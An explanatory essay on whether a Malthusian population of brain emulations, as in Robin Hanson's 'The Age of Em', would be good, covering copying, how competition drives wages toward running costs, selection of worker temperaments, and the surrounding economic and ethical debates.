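# Whether a Malthusian population of brain emulations would be a good outcome

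## Brain emulations, subsistence and lives worth living

A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has built one. If somebody does, the emulated person could talk, remember their childhood and hold a job, and anyone with spare hardware could quickly start a second copy of them.

Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population tends to grow until incomes fall to what it takes to stay alive. Rich countries escaped that pattern because their incomes grew faster than their populations. Brain emulations could bring it back, since a firm could add workers cheaply and about as fast as it can copy a file. The result might be an enormous population of minds, each earning roughly what it costs to keep it running. Whether that would be very bad or very good depends on what makes a life worth living, and on whether it is good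 for there to be more such lives.

### What counts as an emulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) takes its definition of emulation from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation only has to match its target's outputs, while an emulation must produce them through the same internal causes, down to a chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary, which can write in the diarist's style but will probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out. An emulation would recall the memory or report that there is none.

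The economist Robin Hanson, who has worked out the social consequences of brain emulation at greatest length, calls an emulation an "em". *The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016) describes making one by scanning a human brain and then running a model with the same connections on a fast computer. The first scans would destroy the brain. Hanson also assumes that engineers will not understand brains well enough to redesign them, beyond a limited set of tweaks. His ems are therefore recognisably human, with human moods and attachments, and what people know about good and bad human lives still has some bearing on theirs.

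### Copying, clans and task copies

A copy of an emulation starts as a trained adult, with every memory, skill and habit that its original (the person or earlier copy it comes from) had at the moment of copying. The two then diverge as their experiences differ. Whoever orders the copy needs only blank hardware to run it on, and knows almost exactly what sort of worker they will get. Parents, by contrast, support a child for many years without knowing beforehand who it will be or being able to choose its talents or temperament. Unlike a child, who could have no opinion in advance about coming into existence, a copy remembers what its original thought of the plan to make it.

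Copying also means that a mind need not be lost when it stops running. Hanson estimates that emulations could afford to save an archive copy of themselves at least once every five subjective minutes, so an emulation restarted from its archive would lose at most five minutes of experience. An emulation's speed is adjustable, and the cost of running it is roughly proportional to that speed. A long retirement could therefore be very cheap if the emulation ran slowly. At a thousandth of human speed, it would cost about a thousandth as much as at human speed.

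All the copies that descend from one human form a clan. Hanson expects most wages to go to about a thousand clans, the ones whose human originals turned out to be the most productive workers. If a billion emulations belonged to a thousand clans, the average clan would have a million members; with a trillion emulations it would have a billion. The members would share a personality and a past, and Hanson thinks they would trust one another more than families or identical twins do today.

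Many of these copies would be very short-lived. An emulation could split off a copy in the morning to do one job, then have it end or retire by the close of work. Hanson calls these task copies "spurs." He expects them to do most of the work in this economy, often on jobs that take a subjective hour, and to cost a half or a third as much as permanent workers. Rest presumably explains much of the saving. A permanent worker who is on the job twelve hours of every twenty-four needs two hours of running time for each hour of work, while a copy that starts fresh and stops when it tires needs only one. But whatever a task copy learns disappears with it.

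In Hanson's scenario, emulations don't regard ending a task copy as a death. They think of the copy as a part of themselves that they choose not to remember, like an evening lost to drink. Whether they are right matters a great deal, because on his account most emulations would be temporary copies of this kind, and the typical one would have only a few hours to live.

### The world of *The Age of Em*

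Hanson published a revised edition of the book in 2018. He assumes that emulations are cheap and uses standard economics, physics and social science to work out what would follow. He also mostly assumes competitive markets and light regulation, partly because this makes the analysis easier. He treats the resulting scenario as a baseline and discusses some variations more briefly.

In the baseline scenario, billions or perhaps trillions of emulations live in a few dense, hot cities, where cooling pipes fill about half the volume. The world economy may double every few weeks. The whole era may last only a year or two by the calendar, but the typical emulation runs at about a thousand times human speed, so it would experience that as one or two thousand years.

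Wages in this world are close to the running cost, which is the cost of renting the hardware for one emulation and supplying its energy and cooling. Hanson estimates that almost all wages fall to within about a factor of four of that cost, because employers can keep adding copies of good workers until the gap closes. His emulations work perhaps twelve hours of each subjective day, but they spend their leisure and most of their working hours in virtual realities of great comfort and beauty, and they need never suffer hunger, sickness or physical pain. A "subsistence" wage here means one at or near the running cost, and the wage alone is not enough to judge how the life feels.

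Ordinary humans can no longer earn wages because emulations do the same jobs for less. Humans live instead on investments in the emulation economy. Their share of the world's wealth shrinks, but the total they own grows fast. Hanson compares them to today's retirees, whom workers rarely rob or kill.

Robin Hanson views the em world favourably, writing, "To most ems, it seems good to be an em." He thinks it also does well on a utilitarian count of how many creatures find their lives worth living, because productive people tend to be happier. But that correlation comes from present-day humans, whose wages and working lives differ a great deal from those of emulations, so it is weak evidence for such a large conclusion.

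### Welfare and the neutral level

Welfare is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. A doctor who ruins her health in an epidemic may have a life that is very good for her patients but bad for her, and only the effect on her counts toward her welfare. Philosophers disagree about what welfare consists of. Hedonists think only the pleasantness of experience matters. Others think welfare consists of getting what one wants, or that things like knowledge and friendship are good for people whether or not they enjoy them. The disagreement matters for Hanson's workaholic emulations. One that loves its job and rarely leaves it does well if welfare is pleasure or satisfied desire, but may do less well if a good life also needs variety, children or leisure.

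The neutral level is the zero point on the scale of welfare. A life with welfare above it is worth living for the person who lives it, and a life below it is bad for that person overall. The neutral level is not a poverty line, nor is it the point at which someone would choose to die, since people can go on living a bad life out of fear or duty.

A simple way to make this precise is to give each moment $t$ a welfare $w(t)$, which is positive if the moment is better for the person than dreamless sleep and negative if it is worse. Lifetime welfare is then the sum over the whole life:

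$$W = \int_0^T w(t)\,dt$$

The life is worth living if $W > 0$, and barely so if $W$ is just above zero. Many philosophers object to simply adding up a life's moments. They think, for instance, that a life that improves is better than one with the same moments in reverse. But the formula is good enough to show two oddities about emulations.

For an emulation, $t$ has to be subjective time, because otherwise a fast mind would seem to have almost no life. Running cost is roughly proportional to speed, so a subjective hour costs about the same whether it takes an hour or a few seconds of clock time. A fixed budget therefore buys about the same amount of experience at any speed.

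The other concerns task copies. Suppose that each waking hour of a decent life is worth 1. A human who lives for eighty years, awake sixteen hours a day, has a lifetime welfare of about 467,000. A task copy that enjoys one equally decent hour and then ends has a lifetime welfare of 1. If the copy is a new person, its life is barely worth living, but only because it is short. If the copy is a side branch of a longer life, it is an ordinary good hour in that life. Total welfare is the same either way, but the number of lives and the average welfare per life differ.

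### Three questions that people run together

People arguing about the em world tend to mix up the questions of whether it will happen, whether it would be better than some alternative, and whether it would be permissible to bring it about. Someone can answer yes to any one of these and no to the other two.

Most of Hanson's book tries to forecast whether such a population will come about, supposing that emulations become cheap, "perhaps within a century". Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* makes the bolder forecast that the first human emulation will likely arrive within the next few decades. Hanson grants that even with the technology, strong global regulation of copying could prevent his scenario, although he thinks the surveillance this regulation would need is hard to manage. He also expected other kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive,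 which would leave emulations plenty of paid work. That order of events looks much less likely in 2026 than it did when he wrote.

By late 2026, researchers could run the wiring of a fly's entire central nervous system on a computer, but the simulated fly could not walk unaided. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025) mapped that system in a male fruit fly in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, and another map covers a female. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems attracted wide attention with a virtual fly that walked to food, groomed itself and ate. But the company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that a handful of signals from the brain model steered controllers that already imitated fly movements, and that learning and hormonal changes were largely missing. In a November preprint, *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) tested how much the wiring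 could do without such controllers, running the male and female maps as networks of roughly 160,000 simplified neurons each. The fly extended its feeding tube in response to sugar, and its legs resisted a push, but neither network could hold the body upright, coordinate six legs or keep the fly stable in the air without engineered controllers. Emulating a human brain is much further off. Zanichelli and colleagues report that, as of September 2025, the largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses was about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole, and people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

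None of this settles whether the em world would be better than an alternative. The answer depends on the alternative. If emulations' lives are worth living, it is easy to argue that the em world is better than a planet with no minds. It is much harder to argue that it is better than a future with fewer emulations on higher incomes, or one in which humans stay in charge and nobody builds emulations. These comparisons involve populations of very different sizes, and philosophers working on population ethics have not found a rule for them that everyone accepts. Adding up welfare, which seems a natural rule, implies the Repugnant Conclusion that for any population of excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living would be better.

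Whether an act is permissible is a different question from which outcome is best. Someone might believe that the em world contains more good than any alternative and still think it wrong to create a mind for a single workday and then end it. Someone might also regret the whole development but blame no one for it, if each firm copied only willing workers who were glad to exist. If competition makes the em world unavoidable, no single decision brings it about, and the useful question becomes how people may act within it, although being unavoidable would not make it good.

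### Two assumptions

The arguments from here on grant two things: that emulations are conscious, and that each copy's welfare counts separately. Philosophers dispute both.

The usual argument that an emulation would be conscious is that if it reproduces the causes inside a brain, and not just the outputs, it also reproduces whatever leads people to say that they are in pain or in love. It would be strange if everything that causes those reports remained but the feelings did not. Opponents reply that a simulation need not have the properties of what it simulates, just as a simulated storm gets nobody wet. Consciousness may depend on living tissue, or on the physical layout of the machine, as it does in integrated information theory. If it depends on layout, a perfect emulation on an ordinary digital computer might feel almost nothing. Brain emulation research cannot settle this at present,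 and Zanichelli and colleagues leave the topic out of their survey.

How good the em world is depends heavily on whether emulations are conscious. If they feel nothing, its value depends on how its few billion comfortable humans fare. Someone who is unsure might multiply the total welfare emulations would have if conscious by the probability that they are. This brings the total closer to zero but doesn't change whether it is good or bad. With a trillion emulations, even a probability of one in ten gives an expected hundred billion conscious minds.

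The assumption that each copy's welfare counts separately is open to question because the copies are so alike. Suppose that two computers run the same emulation through the same hour, with identical inputs. Some would call this one experience with two physical bases, so that the second computer adds no welfare. Others would call it two experiences, because switching off either machine would leave the other's hour untouched. In practice, copies begin to diverge as soon as they see or hear different things, so perfect duplicates would be rare but near-duplicates would be common. Anyone who discounts perfect duplicates therefore has to explain why a difference as small as a few words in an email should restore full value to the second copy.

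Another challenge is that a whole clan might be one person living many stretches of life in parallel. If so, the em world would contain about a thousand very large people rather than a trillion small ones, and ending a task copy would be much more like forgetting than killing. However, copies do not share experiences as they have them, so one copy's hour of misery would feel no better if a million clan-mates were content. This is a strong reason to count each copy's welfare separately.

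## How copying drives wages down to running costs

Hanson (1994) made most of the wage argument in *If Uploads Come First*, more than twenty years before *The Age of Em*. He built it around an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't care whether there are more people like her. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. The original will keep her possessions, her spouse and her job, and the copy will have to start from scratch.

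### The contract lawyer

An emulated lawyer might agree to be copied if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living. The copy can earn a lawyer's wage at once, so her decision depends on whether that wage would cover the minimum standard of living she would accept for the copy.

The copy doesn't need savings, because it could borrow the price of its own hardware. If lawyers earn well above her minimum, the copy could still be glad to exist while it repays the loan. The lender could be the original or an outside investor, who might prefer a share of the copy's earnings to fixed repayments. Credit lets the population grow much faster, because a copy can start repaying almost immediately, whereas human parents mostly never get back what they spend on a child. The number of copies then depends on what they can earn, and hardly at all on how much their originals have saved.

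The lawyer probably does care whether she has copies. She might enjoy the company and dislike the competition. These feelings raise or lower the minimum expected income at which she would agree to another copy, but she still has a minimum. As long as contract law pays more than that, she keeps agreeing, and each copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers and lowers the wage a little.

Hanson grants that many emulations, perhaps most, would refuse to reason this way, but their refusal does little to hold wages up. Suppose that ninety-nine out of a hundred emulated lawyers won't make copies for a wage below 4, and the other will accept as little as 1. Once the wage drops below 4, the ninety-nine stop copying, but the hundredth continues until her copies fill the market and the wage falls to 1. The others can then accept that wage or leave the trade. Today, one lawyer who will work for very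 little has almost no effect on what lawyers earn, because she can only do one lawyer's work.

Hanson adds in a footnote that the few willing to copy themselves must be numerous enough that they can't conspire to keep wages high. A lawyer with no rivals would notice that her thousand-and-first copy lowers the wages of the first thousand, and she might stop making copies.

The same process applies to trades that no emulation has trained for. If the wage would exceed some emulation's minimum even after subtracting the cost of learning the job, a lender can profit by paying for a copy to learn it. Hanson expects some delays. Early emulations would lack good bodies, people learn most jobs by working alongside others, and a huge family of near-identical minds might be short of new ideas. These obstacles could slow the fall in wages, or keep wages higher in creative work, but they don't stop the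 process in a trade like contract law, where having many standardised workers might even help by building a shared reputation.

### Two places where the fall could stop

Hanson describes two limits on how far copying can lower wages. Wages reach a values limit when almost no capable, versatile emulation thinks another copy is worth making at the current wage, even though a copy could live on it. They reach a subsistence limit when any further cut in emulations' living standards would make them so much less productive that they couldn't earn enough to pay for even the lower standard.

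At a values limit, wages stop falling because the remaining candidates expect that a copy's life would not be good enough. The existing copies come from originals who expected otherwise, and they earn at least the wage those originals demanded. At a subsistence limit, wages stop falling because copies could not cover their running costs on less, regardless of whether anyone likes the life.

Hanson thinks the values limit would hold if typical values stayed as they are, since few people today who would make productive emulations would work for subsistence wages. He expects typical values to change, because copying multiplies the minds that accept the lowest wages. But he doesn't predict that emulations will become as poor as possible. Clans that make copies just because they like having them grow quickly but later lose out, and clans that copy too little shrink as a share of the population.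 The clans that do best over time spend their money wherever it earns the highest long-term return, which can include leisure. Emulations at this kind of subsistence limit could still have whatever rest and comfort pay for themselves in better work, but not the extras that Hanson calls "frills".

### The wage formula

io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, an interview Hanson gave while he was writing the book, has a compact version of the result. Once factories can make emulation hardware quickly, he says, the wage in each type of job must fall to the sum of three costs. In symbols,

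$$w = c + \frac{T}{n} + p$$

where $c$ is the running cost, $T$ is the cost of training one emulation for the job, $n$ is the number of trained copies, and $p$ is whatever extra payoff it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for that job.

The training cost that each copy must recover falls quickly as the number of copies grows. If training a lawyer costs 1,000 and the clan then makes 10,000 copies of her, each copy has to recover only 0.1. A human law school can't spread its costs this way because it has to teach every student separately.

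The premium $p$ depends on how much competition a clan faces. If only one clan has trained for a job, it can charge far more than its costs, as a software company with no rivals can. Competition from a second clan would lower the price, but that clan won't pay for training if it expects the price to fall to the running cost as soon as it enters. The premium therefore has to be large enough to make entry worthwhile, and it should be small where many clans could do the job about equally well.

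The formula does not include talent. In a book passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes at Econlib, Hanson argues that most of the extra pay smarter or healthier workers get today would disappear, because the most gifted emulation is as easy to copy as any other. Employers would then hire relatively more lawyers and fewer janitors, since lawyers would no longer cost much more than janitors.

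The formula applies whether or not emulations are free. Supply and demand set the price of the work, and an owner who collected an emulation's wage would also have to pay its running cost. Hanson concludes that slavery would bring in little profit when wages are near subsistence, although that does not rule it out.

Hanson (2016) estimates that wages would end up within about a factor of four of running costs, assuming that emulations of 1,000 different humans compete for jobs and that 1,000 useful tweaks to those minds are available. A larger pool of candidates makes it more likely that the second-best clan for a job is nearly as good as the best, which keeps wages closer to running costs. Still, an emulation earning four times its running cost could spend three-quarters of its wage on other things.

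### A model economy

A very small economy shows where the money goes. Suppose that output depends on capital $K$, meaning buildings and equipment, and on the number of workers $N$:

$$Y = 10\sqrt{K N}$$

Capital is fixed at 100, so output is $100\sqrt{N}$. Competing employers pay each worker what the last worker adds to output, which is the derivative of output with respect to $N$:

$$w = \frac{50}{\sqrt{N}}$$

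With this formula, half of all output always goes to wages and the other half to capital owners as rent. At first, 100 humans do all the work and own all the capital in equal shares. Output is 1,000, and each human gets 5 in wages and 5 in rent.

Then emulations take over all the work. Each has running costs of 0.5 units of output, and the humans stop earning wages and live on the rent they collect.

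| Workers | Wage | Output | Total wages | Income of each human owner |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 humans | 5.0 | 1,000 | 500 | 10 |
| 625 emulations | 2.0 | 2,500 | 1,250 | 12.5 |
| 2,500 emulations | 1.0 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 25 |
| 10,000 emulations | 0.5 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 50 |

At a wage of 2.0, an emulation earns four times its running cost, the edge of Hanson's range. When the wage reaches 0.5, it has nothing left after paying to run, and nobody gains by making another one. As the wage falls from 2.0 to 0.5, the human owners' income quadruples, because each additional worker makes the same equipment more productive and the owners collect half of the increase in output.

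The owners would lose income at first. If 100 emulations replaced the 100 human workers, each human would lose 5 in wages and gain nothing, and their income would return to 10 only once there were 400 emulations. A human who owned no capital would never recover the lost wages.

Wages in the model would stay higher if the willing emulations could collude. Suppose a single clan supplied all the workers and wanted to maximize its members' total income after running costs. It would stop at 2,500 members, with a wage of 1.0, because one more copy would have 0.5 left after running costs but would reduce the others' combined wages by 0.5. If two equal clans each chose their own size in this way, taking the other's size as given, they would have 5,625 members altogether and a wage of about 0.67. With ten clans, there would be about 9,000 emulations earning 0.53. A few competing clans are therefore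 enough to bring the wage most of the way down to running costs, even if each considers its own members' wages.

### How near is "near subsistence"?

In Bayesian Investor's *Book review*, Peter McCluskey writes that emulations can restrain wage competition somewhat, though less than they would like. He complains that Hanson's book leaves unclear whether wages would then be 50% above subsistence or 1%. He reads Hanson as hinting at 50%. A commenter on the review, evidently Hanson, concedes the point and guesses that 10% is typical, with variation between individuals.

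In the model economy, a wage 50% above the running cost is 0.75, and at that wage there are about 4,400 emulations. There are about 8,300 when the wage is 10% above the running cost, and about 9,800 when it is 1% above. Between McCluskey's two figures, 50% and 1%, the number of emulations roughly doubles, while the spare income of each one falls from 0.25 to 0.005. Competition between five or six equal clans would produce a margin close to Hanson's 10%. Even if the world had a thousand clans, it isn't obvious that many more than five or six would seriously compete in any one specialised job.

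The 10% guess is also hard to reconcile with the factor of four, unless they measure different things. The factor of four applies to almost all jobs and is the ratio of wages to the cost of hardware and utilities. If "subsistence" in Hanson's comment also includes training debts and the leisure an emulation needs to stay productive, a typical wage could be 10% above subsistence and still be well above the hardware cost. Hanson doesn't say that it includes these, and McCluskey's complaint seems fair.

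McCluskey also doubts that low wages make emulations poor in any objective sense. On some measures they would be rich compared with people today but have high living expenses, like someone on a large salary in an expensive city. He doesn't think any unit of value could settle whether they are poor or are rich with high expenses.

Caplan accepts that copying would drive wages down to subsistence, but he objects to the word "subsistence". He writes that the Malthusian model has been a colossal failure for biological humans for centuries, but will finally work once minds can be copied like software. After a conversation with Hanson, he summarized Hanson's position at Econlib (2011): "Simon for people, Malthus for robots." Julian Simon was an economist who thought that growing populations make people richer. On this view, wages fall to subsistence for both humans and machines, but humans also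 own land, capital and robots, so they continue to consume far more than they need to survive.

Caplan returned to the subject when the book came out, with a list of objections at Econlib (2016). One responded to Hanson's reminder that near-subsistence wages applied to almost all animals who ever lived and to almost all humans until a few hundred years ago. Caplan said that telling middle-class parents this about their own child's future would make them feel worse. Hanson replied that calling a fact worth remembering is different from telling people not to worry. In a shorter assessment, also at Econlib (2016), Caplan complained that Hanson describes the scenario in "lurid language" and then wonders why readers are afraid. In plain English, Caplan said, biological humans would enjoy immense prosperity.

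Caplan is right that "subsistence wages" is a misleading summary of how humans would live. In the last row of the table, the wage is a tenth of what it was, but human owners have five times their old income. However, his slogan leaves out who gets the plenty. ThinkProgress' *Bryan Caplan's Case For Socialism* suggests that it goes to capital, while labour gets subsistence. Humans prosper in the model because they own capital, and an emulation that owned a share of it would prosper too.

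In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007), Hanson points out that an emulation's subsistence level would be far below a human's. A human with no assets could therefore starve on a wage that would support an emulation. Hanson also tells the bioethicist James Hughes that the only way to keep wages far above the cost of creating emulations is to prevent the vast majority of them from existing. Holding the wage at 2.0 in the model would mean 625 emulations instead of 10,000.

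### What if capital can be built quickly too?

The model makes the strong assumption that capital stays at 100 while the number of workers grows a hundredfold. If capital also grew a hundredfold, so would output, and the wage would still be 5. An economy full of fast, cheap workers could presumably build factories quickly, which might suggest that wages needn't fall at all.

They can still fall, because emulation hardware is capital too, and investors choose whether to build more of it or more of everything else. Suppose that one emulation's hardware costs as much as $h$ units of ordinary capital, and ignore energy and cooling. Investors will keep building whichever earns more until a wage from one emulation equals the rent on $h$ units of capital. In the model, the wage is $5\sqrt{K/N}$ and the rent on a unit of capital is $5\sqrt{N/K}$, so these are equal when

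$$\frac{K}{N} = h \qquad\text{and}\qquad w = 5\sqrt{h}$$

If an emulation costs a hundredth as much as a unit of ordinary capital, the wage falls to 0.5, regardless of how fast anyone can build. If it costs the same as one unit, the wage stays at 5, and if it costs four units, the wage rises to 10. Each human worker started with one unit of capital, so wages fall when an emulation costs less than the equipment a worker already uses and rise when it costs more.

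The economist Philip Trammell derives a more general version in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, where he compares adding robots that can do everything humans can to increasing the human population. Extra people don't lower wages if capital keeps pace with population. Robots lower wages if they are cheap relative to other equipment, because it is then profitable to build many robots and comparatively little equipment for them to work with.

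Hanson's earlier *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* presents a formal growth model in which people can produce every kind of capital instantly, including machine minds. In the model, wages rise at first, while computers do only a few jobs and make human workers more productive. Once it pays to build machines that replace workers outright, the same comparison between investments ties the wage to the price of a computer. If computer prices halve every two years, so do wages. With parameters Hanson calls conservative, economic growth rises from 4.3% to 45% a year, and income per human can climb rapidly if humans keep a fixed share of capital.

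An emulation's main expense is the computer it runs on, so falling wages are less of a threat to it if computer prices fall too. If its wage and its hardware rent both halve, it can still pay the rent, although it can afford less of anything that hasn't become cheaper.

Caplan thinks the growth rates are absurd. He expects hundreds of bottlenecks, from zoning to natural resources, and puts the chance that emulations would make the world economy double every month at one in a million at most. Hanson answers that people could have said the same before farming or industry, and that his book is about what happens after the obstacles are gone. Even if Caplan is right, slow growth wouldn't protect wages. If zoning delays factories and railways more than computer hardware, there will be more workers for each factory, and the economy will look more like the model with fixed capital. Wages would stay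 high only if the bottlenecks slowed the production of hardware.

### The debate over Barnett's claim

In 2025, economists and forecasters debated a similar argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI) instead of emulations. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, by Matthew Barnett, defines AGI as technology that can substitute for human workers in every task. Barnett guesses that the chance of human wages falling below what a person needs to survive is 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100.

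He begins with a production function like the one above. If AGI workers multiply faster than roads and factories, each extra worker adds less and wages fall. He then concedes that AGI would also speed up construction and research, which could keep wages rising for many years. In the longer term, he argues, technology can't improve forever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about $10^{129}$, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, land and energy become the constraint, because investment can't create more of them. More workers and machines then share the same resources, and wages drop.

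Barnett accepts the common reply that humans will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning a task at which they are least bad relative to the machines. But Barnett points out that this advantage does not determine how much they are paid, so a human might have work and still earn too little from it to buy food.

A power loom raised the value of the person operating it because it needed an operator. AGI is also a machine, but it could do the operator's job too, so it wouldn't raise wages the way machines have for two centuries.

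Trammell finds that when machines are perfect substitutes for people, wages fall reliably only if there are decreasing returns to scale, so that doubling all the workers and all the capital less than doubles output. With constant returns, wages could rise or fall. Even if a robot could do a person's job for a kilowatt-hour of electricity, the person might still be worth hiring, because electricity would then be very valuable. Trammell thinks constant returns are a reasonable approximation for now, because natural resources account for only a small share of spending. Barnett replied in the comments that Trammell's conditions for falling wages were almost exactly his own, and that he found them fairly plausible.

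Barnett's position looks stronger for emulations than for AI in the near future. An emulation of a good lawyer would be close to a perfect substitute for a lawyer, at least for desk work. And Trammell defends constant returns only for economies not too far from today's. Hanson's working assumption is that the emulation economy doubles every month, which would make it about 4,000 times larger after a year. At that rate, the scarcity of land and energy that Barnett puts in the distant future could arrive very soon.

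Barnett's argument also applies to the emulations themselves. They are human minds with human inefficiencies, and an artificial mind might do the same work for less. If such a mind cost 0.1 to run in the model economy, competition would push the wage down to 0.1. An emulation with a running cost of 0.5 could no longer earn enough to cover it, so nobody would copy it for profit. The Malthusian population would then consist of artificial minds, and any remaining emulations would need savings or charity, like the humans they had replaced.

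## Which minds competition would multiply

In the contract-law example, copies of the one lawyer in a hundred who would work for a wage of 1 filled the market. They share her temper, her sense of humour and how she feels about getting up in the morning, so how happy the em world is depends a great deal on what she is like.

Selection is the process by which minds with some traits come to be copied more than others. Three traits matter directly here: how productive a mind is, whether it agrees to be copied, and how little it will work for. The last should be measured against output. Hanson notes that the wages which decide the contest are wages per unit produced, not per hour. If an emulation produces $q$ units of work and won't accept less than $m$ for them, her lowest price per unit is

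$$\frac{m}{q}$$

and among the minds that agree to copying, the one with the lowest price wins.

Suppose a gloomy lawyer produces 1 unit and accepts an income of 0.6, a little above the running cost of 0.5 in the model economy. A cheerful lawyer wants 0.7 because she values her free time. If they are equally productive, the gloomy lawyer's copies take the market. If cheerfulness makes her 12% more productive, her price per unit falls to about 0.63 and she still loses. If it makes her 20% more productive, her price falls to about 0.58 and she wins. Happiness affects the result only by raising output, lowering the income a mind insists on, or making it more willing to be copied.

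How unusual the winners would be depends partly on how rare the necessary attitudes are. In the comments on *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, someone who appears to be Hanson argues that if many people would make copies who earn low wages, employers need little "selection power" to find them. For example, if talent follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 candidates is on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. If only half of them are willing, the best willing candidate is still 3.0 above it on average. If only ten are willing, the best is only 1.5 above it, and employers give up a lot of talent to get the attitude they need. But with billions of humans to choose from, employers would have millions of candidates even if the attitude were rare.

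Another commenter points out that some egoists would agree to be copied with almost no assurance about what happens to the copy, because they don't identify with it. Their willingness is not evidence that the copy will enjoy its life.

### Why values could change within months

Hanson thinks that evolution has always shaped human values, but too slowly to keep up with recent history. As an example of what it might eventually do, he cites the Hutterites, a North American religious group who averaged nine children per family for a century. At nine children per couple, each generation is 4.5 times as large as the last. If every child stayed in the group and everyone else's numbers held steady, a group that began as one person in a million would equal the rest of the population after about nine generations, or well over two centuries. A clan of emulations that doubled every month would do the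 same in about twenty months.

Copying also transmits values more reliably than raising children does. A copy starts with all of its original's values, whereas Hutterite children may leave their community, and many people pick up their opinions from friends or books.

Lenders would speed up this selection. Because they want to be repaid, Hanson expects them to look for capable people with the most "extreme and pliable" values and finance copies of those people first. He adds that someone could try drugs or even torture on an emulation, rerunning the experiment from the same starting point until something worked. He doesn't advocate this, and he suspects that ordinary human values are varied and flexible enough to make it unnecessary.

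Exact copying speeds up selection but also limits it, because selection can only choose among differences that exist. Once the descendants of a few very willing people dominate, Hanson says, values can change only as fast as individuals drift with age or adjust to extreme circumstances. He expects some variety even within a clan. Identical twins who live together differ more than twins raised apart, he claims, and he expects a member of a million-copy family to try even harder to be different. The limit on selection is a reason to expect two stages, first a very quick sorting of existing human temperaments, which could not by itself produce a character that no human has ever had, and then a slower change in the temperaments themselves.

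The desire for children may be among the hardest values to change. Early emulation technology probably couldn't produce a baby's brain or model a child's development, and children would rarely repay the cost of raising them when trained adults are so easy to copy. An emulation could therefore strongly want children for many subjective years without being able to have them.

### The model behind the argument

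Hanson cites *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, by the economists Hansson and Stuart (1990), for the claim that evolution favours the largest sustainable population. They model a population whose size depends on its members' preferences. In equilibrium, everyone has the preferences with the highest biological fitness that resources allow, and the population is as large as the environment can support. These people behave as if they were adding up "felicity" (utility in a single period) per person across present and future generations, without giving later generations less weight.

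The result is what economists call the golden rule of saving. If each worker has capital $k$ and produces $f(k)$, and the population grows at rate $n$, then equipping the newcomers takes $nk$ of saving. That leaves consumption per worker of

$$c = f(k) - nk,$$

which is highest where $f'(k) = n$. More capital than this would cost more to maintain than it adds to output. As Collins (2013), in *Natural selection and saving*, points out, people in developed Western countries save much less than the golden rule requires. That is some support for Hanson's view that present-day values are not the ones that long selection would produce.

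The model doesn't imply that the selected people are happy, though. Felicity is whatever their choices maximise, which they might or might not enjoy. The link to fitness also depends on the assumption that people who consume more have more surviving descendants, which Collins (2011), in *Consumption and fitness*, identifies as one of the paper's most important. That is plausible for creatures who need food and warmth, but a virtual garden helps an emulation's clan grow only if it makes the emulation work better.

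The model also predicts different characters in different environments. Hansson and Stuart suggest that harsh natural environments select for a preference for work and for building up capital, and that such places end up with few people and a lot of capital per person. Their work supports the general claim that selection can change how much people like working, but we can't infer from it how much emulations would like it.

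Which clans would win also depends on what limits reproduction. Collins's *Natural selection and the collapse of economic growth* describes a related simulation in which people who strongly prefer having many children to educating a few have an advantage whenever income is above subsistence, and they always push income back down. In Hanson's scenario that advantage doesn't last, because copies cost money and clans that invest well end up with more of it.

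In *Evolved Preferences*, Hanson (1997) takes a description of the good investor from a paper by the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley. They find that selection among asexual lineages favours patience, accurate beliefs and a form of caution in which each doubling of wealth is worth the same as the last. Someone with these preferences who can repeatedly bet at even odds with a 60% chance of winning will stake a fifth of their wealth each time, and in the long run their wealth will grow by about 2% a round. Someone who stakes everything each time has a higher average payoff but is almost certain to go broke. Hanson imagines a future of "very patient risk-averse asexual Bayesians".

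### Caution about money, indifference to ending

A cautious clan could still be reckless with its individual members. Suppose that a copy costs 1 to make and has a 10% chance of earning 15 before it runs out of money and its hardware goes to someone else. If a clan makes a thousand such copies and their outcomes are independent, about a hundred succeed and the other nine hundred stop running, but the clan earns about 1,500 on the 1,000 it spent. If all thousand succeed or fail together, the average return is the same, but the clan has a 90% chance of losing everything it spent.

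The evolutionary economists Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, draw the same distinction for biological creatures. In their models, selection favours individuals who are neutral about independent risks to their number of offspring but more averse to risks that strike everyone at once. Applied to emulations, this fits Hanson's prediction about death. A mind that regards its own ending as losing an evening's memories will accept the profitable gamble and leave more copies than a mind that declines it out of dread.

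### Cheerful workaholics or docile servants?

Hanson expects competition to multiply able people who enjoy working hard and are glad to exist. In *Book Review: Age of Em*, Scott Alexander (2016), a psychiatrist who writes about futurism, explains that companies would mostly copy people who really like hard work and don't miss leisure. An employer would presumably rather hire someone who works late because the job absorbs them than someone who has to be pushed. Alexander accepts that such people might not be unhappy.

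Caplan thinks Hanson hasn't followed his own argument far enough. Hanson often predicts that emulations will do what humans do in similar positions, yet he also insists that only a tiny, carefully chosen group of humans will be copied. At Econlib, Caplan asks why firms wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" people, "humble workaholics with minimal personal life" who serve without complaint. If they did, he says, most of the detail in Hanson's book would be roughly the opposite of what happened. Caplan finds this comforting for humans, because docile emulations wouldn't rebel.

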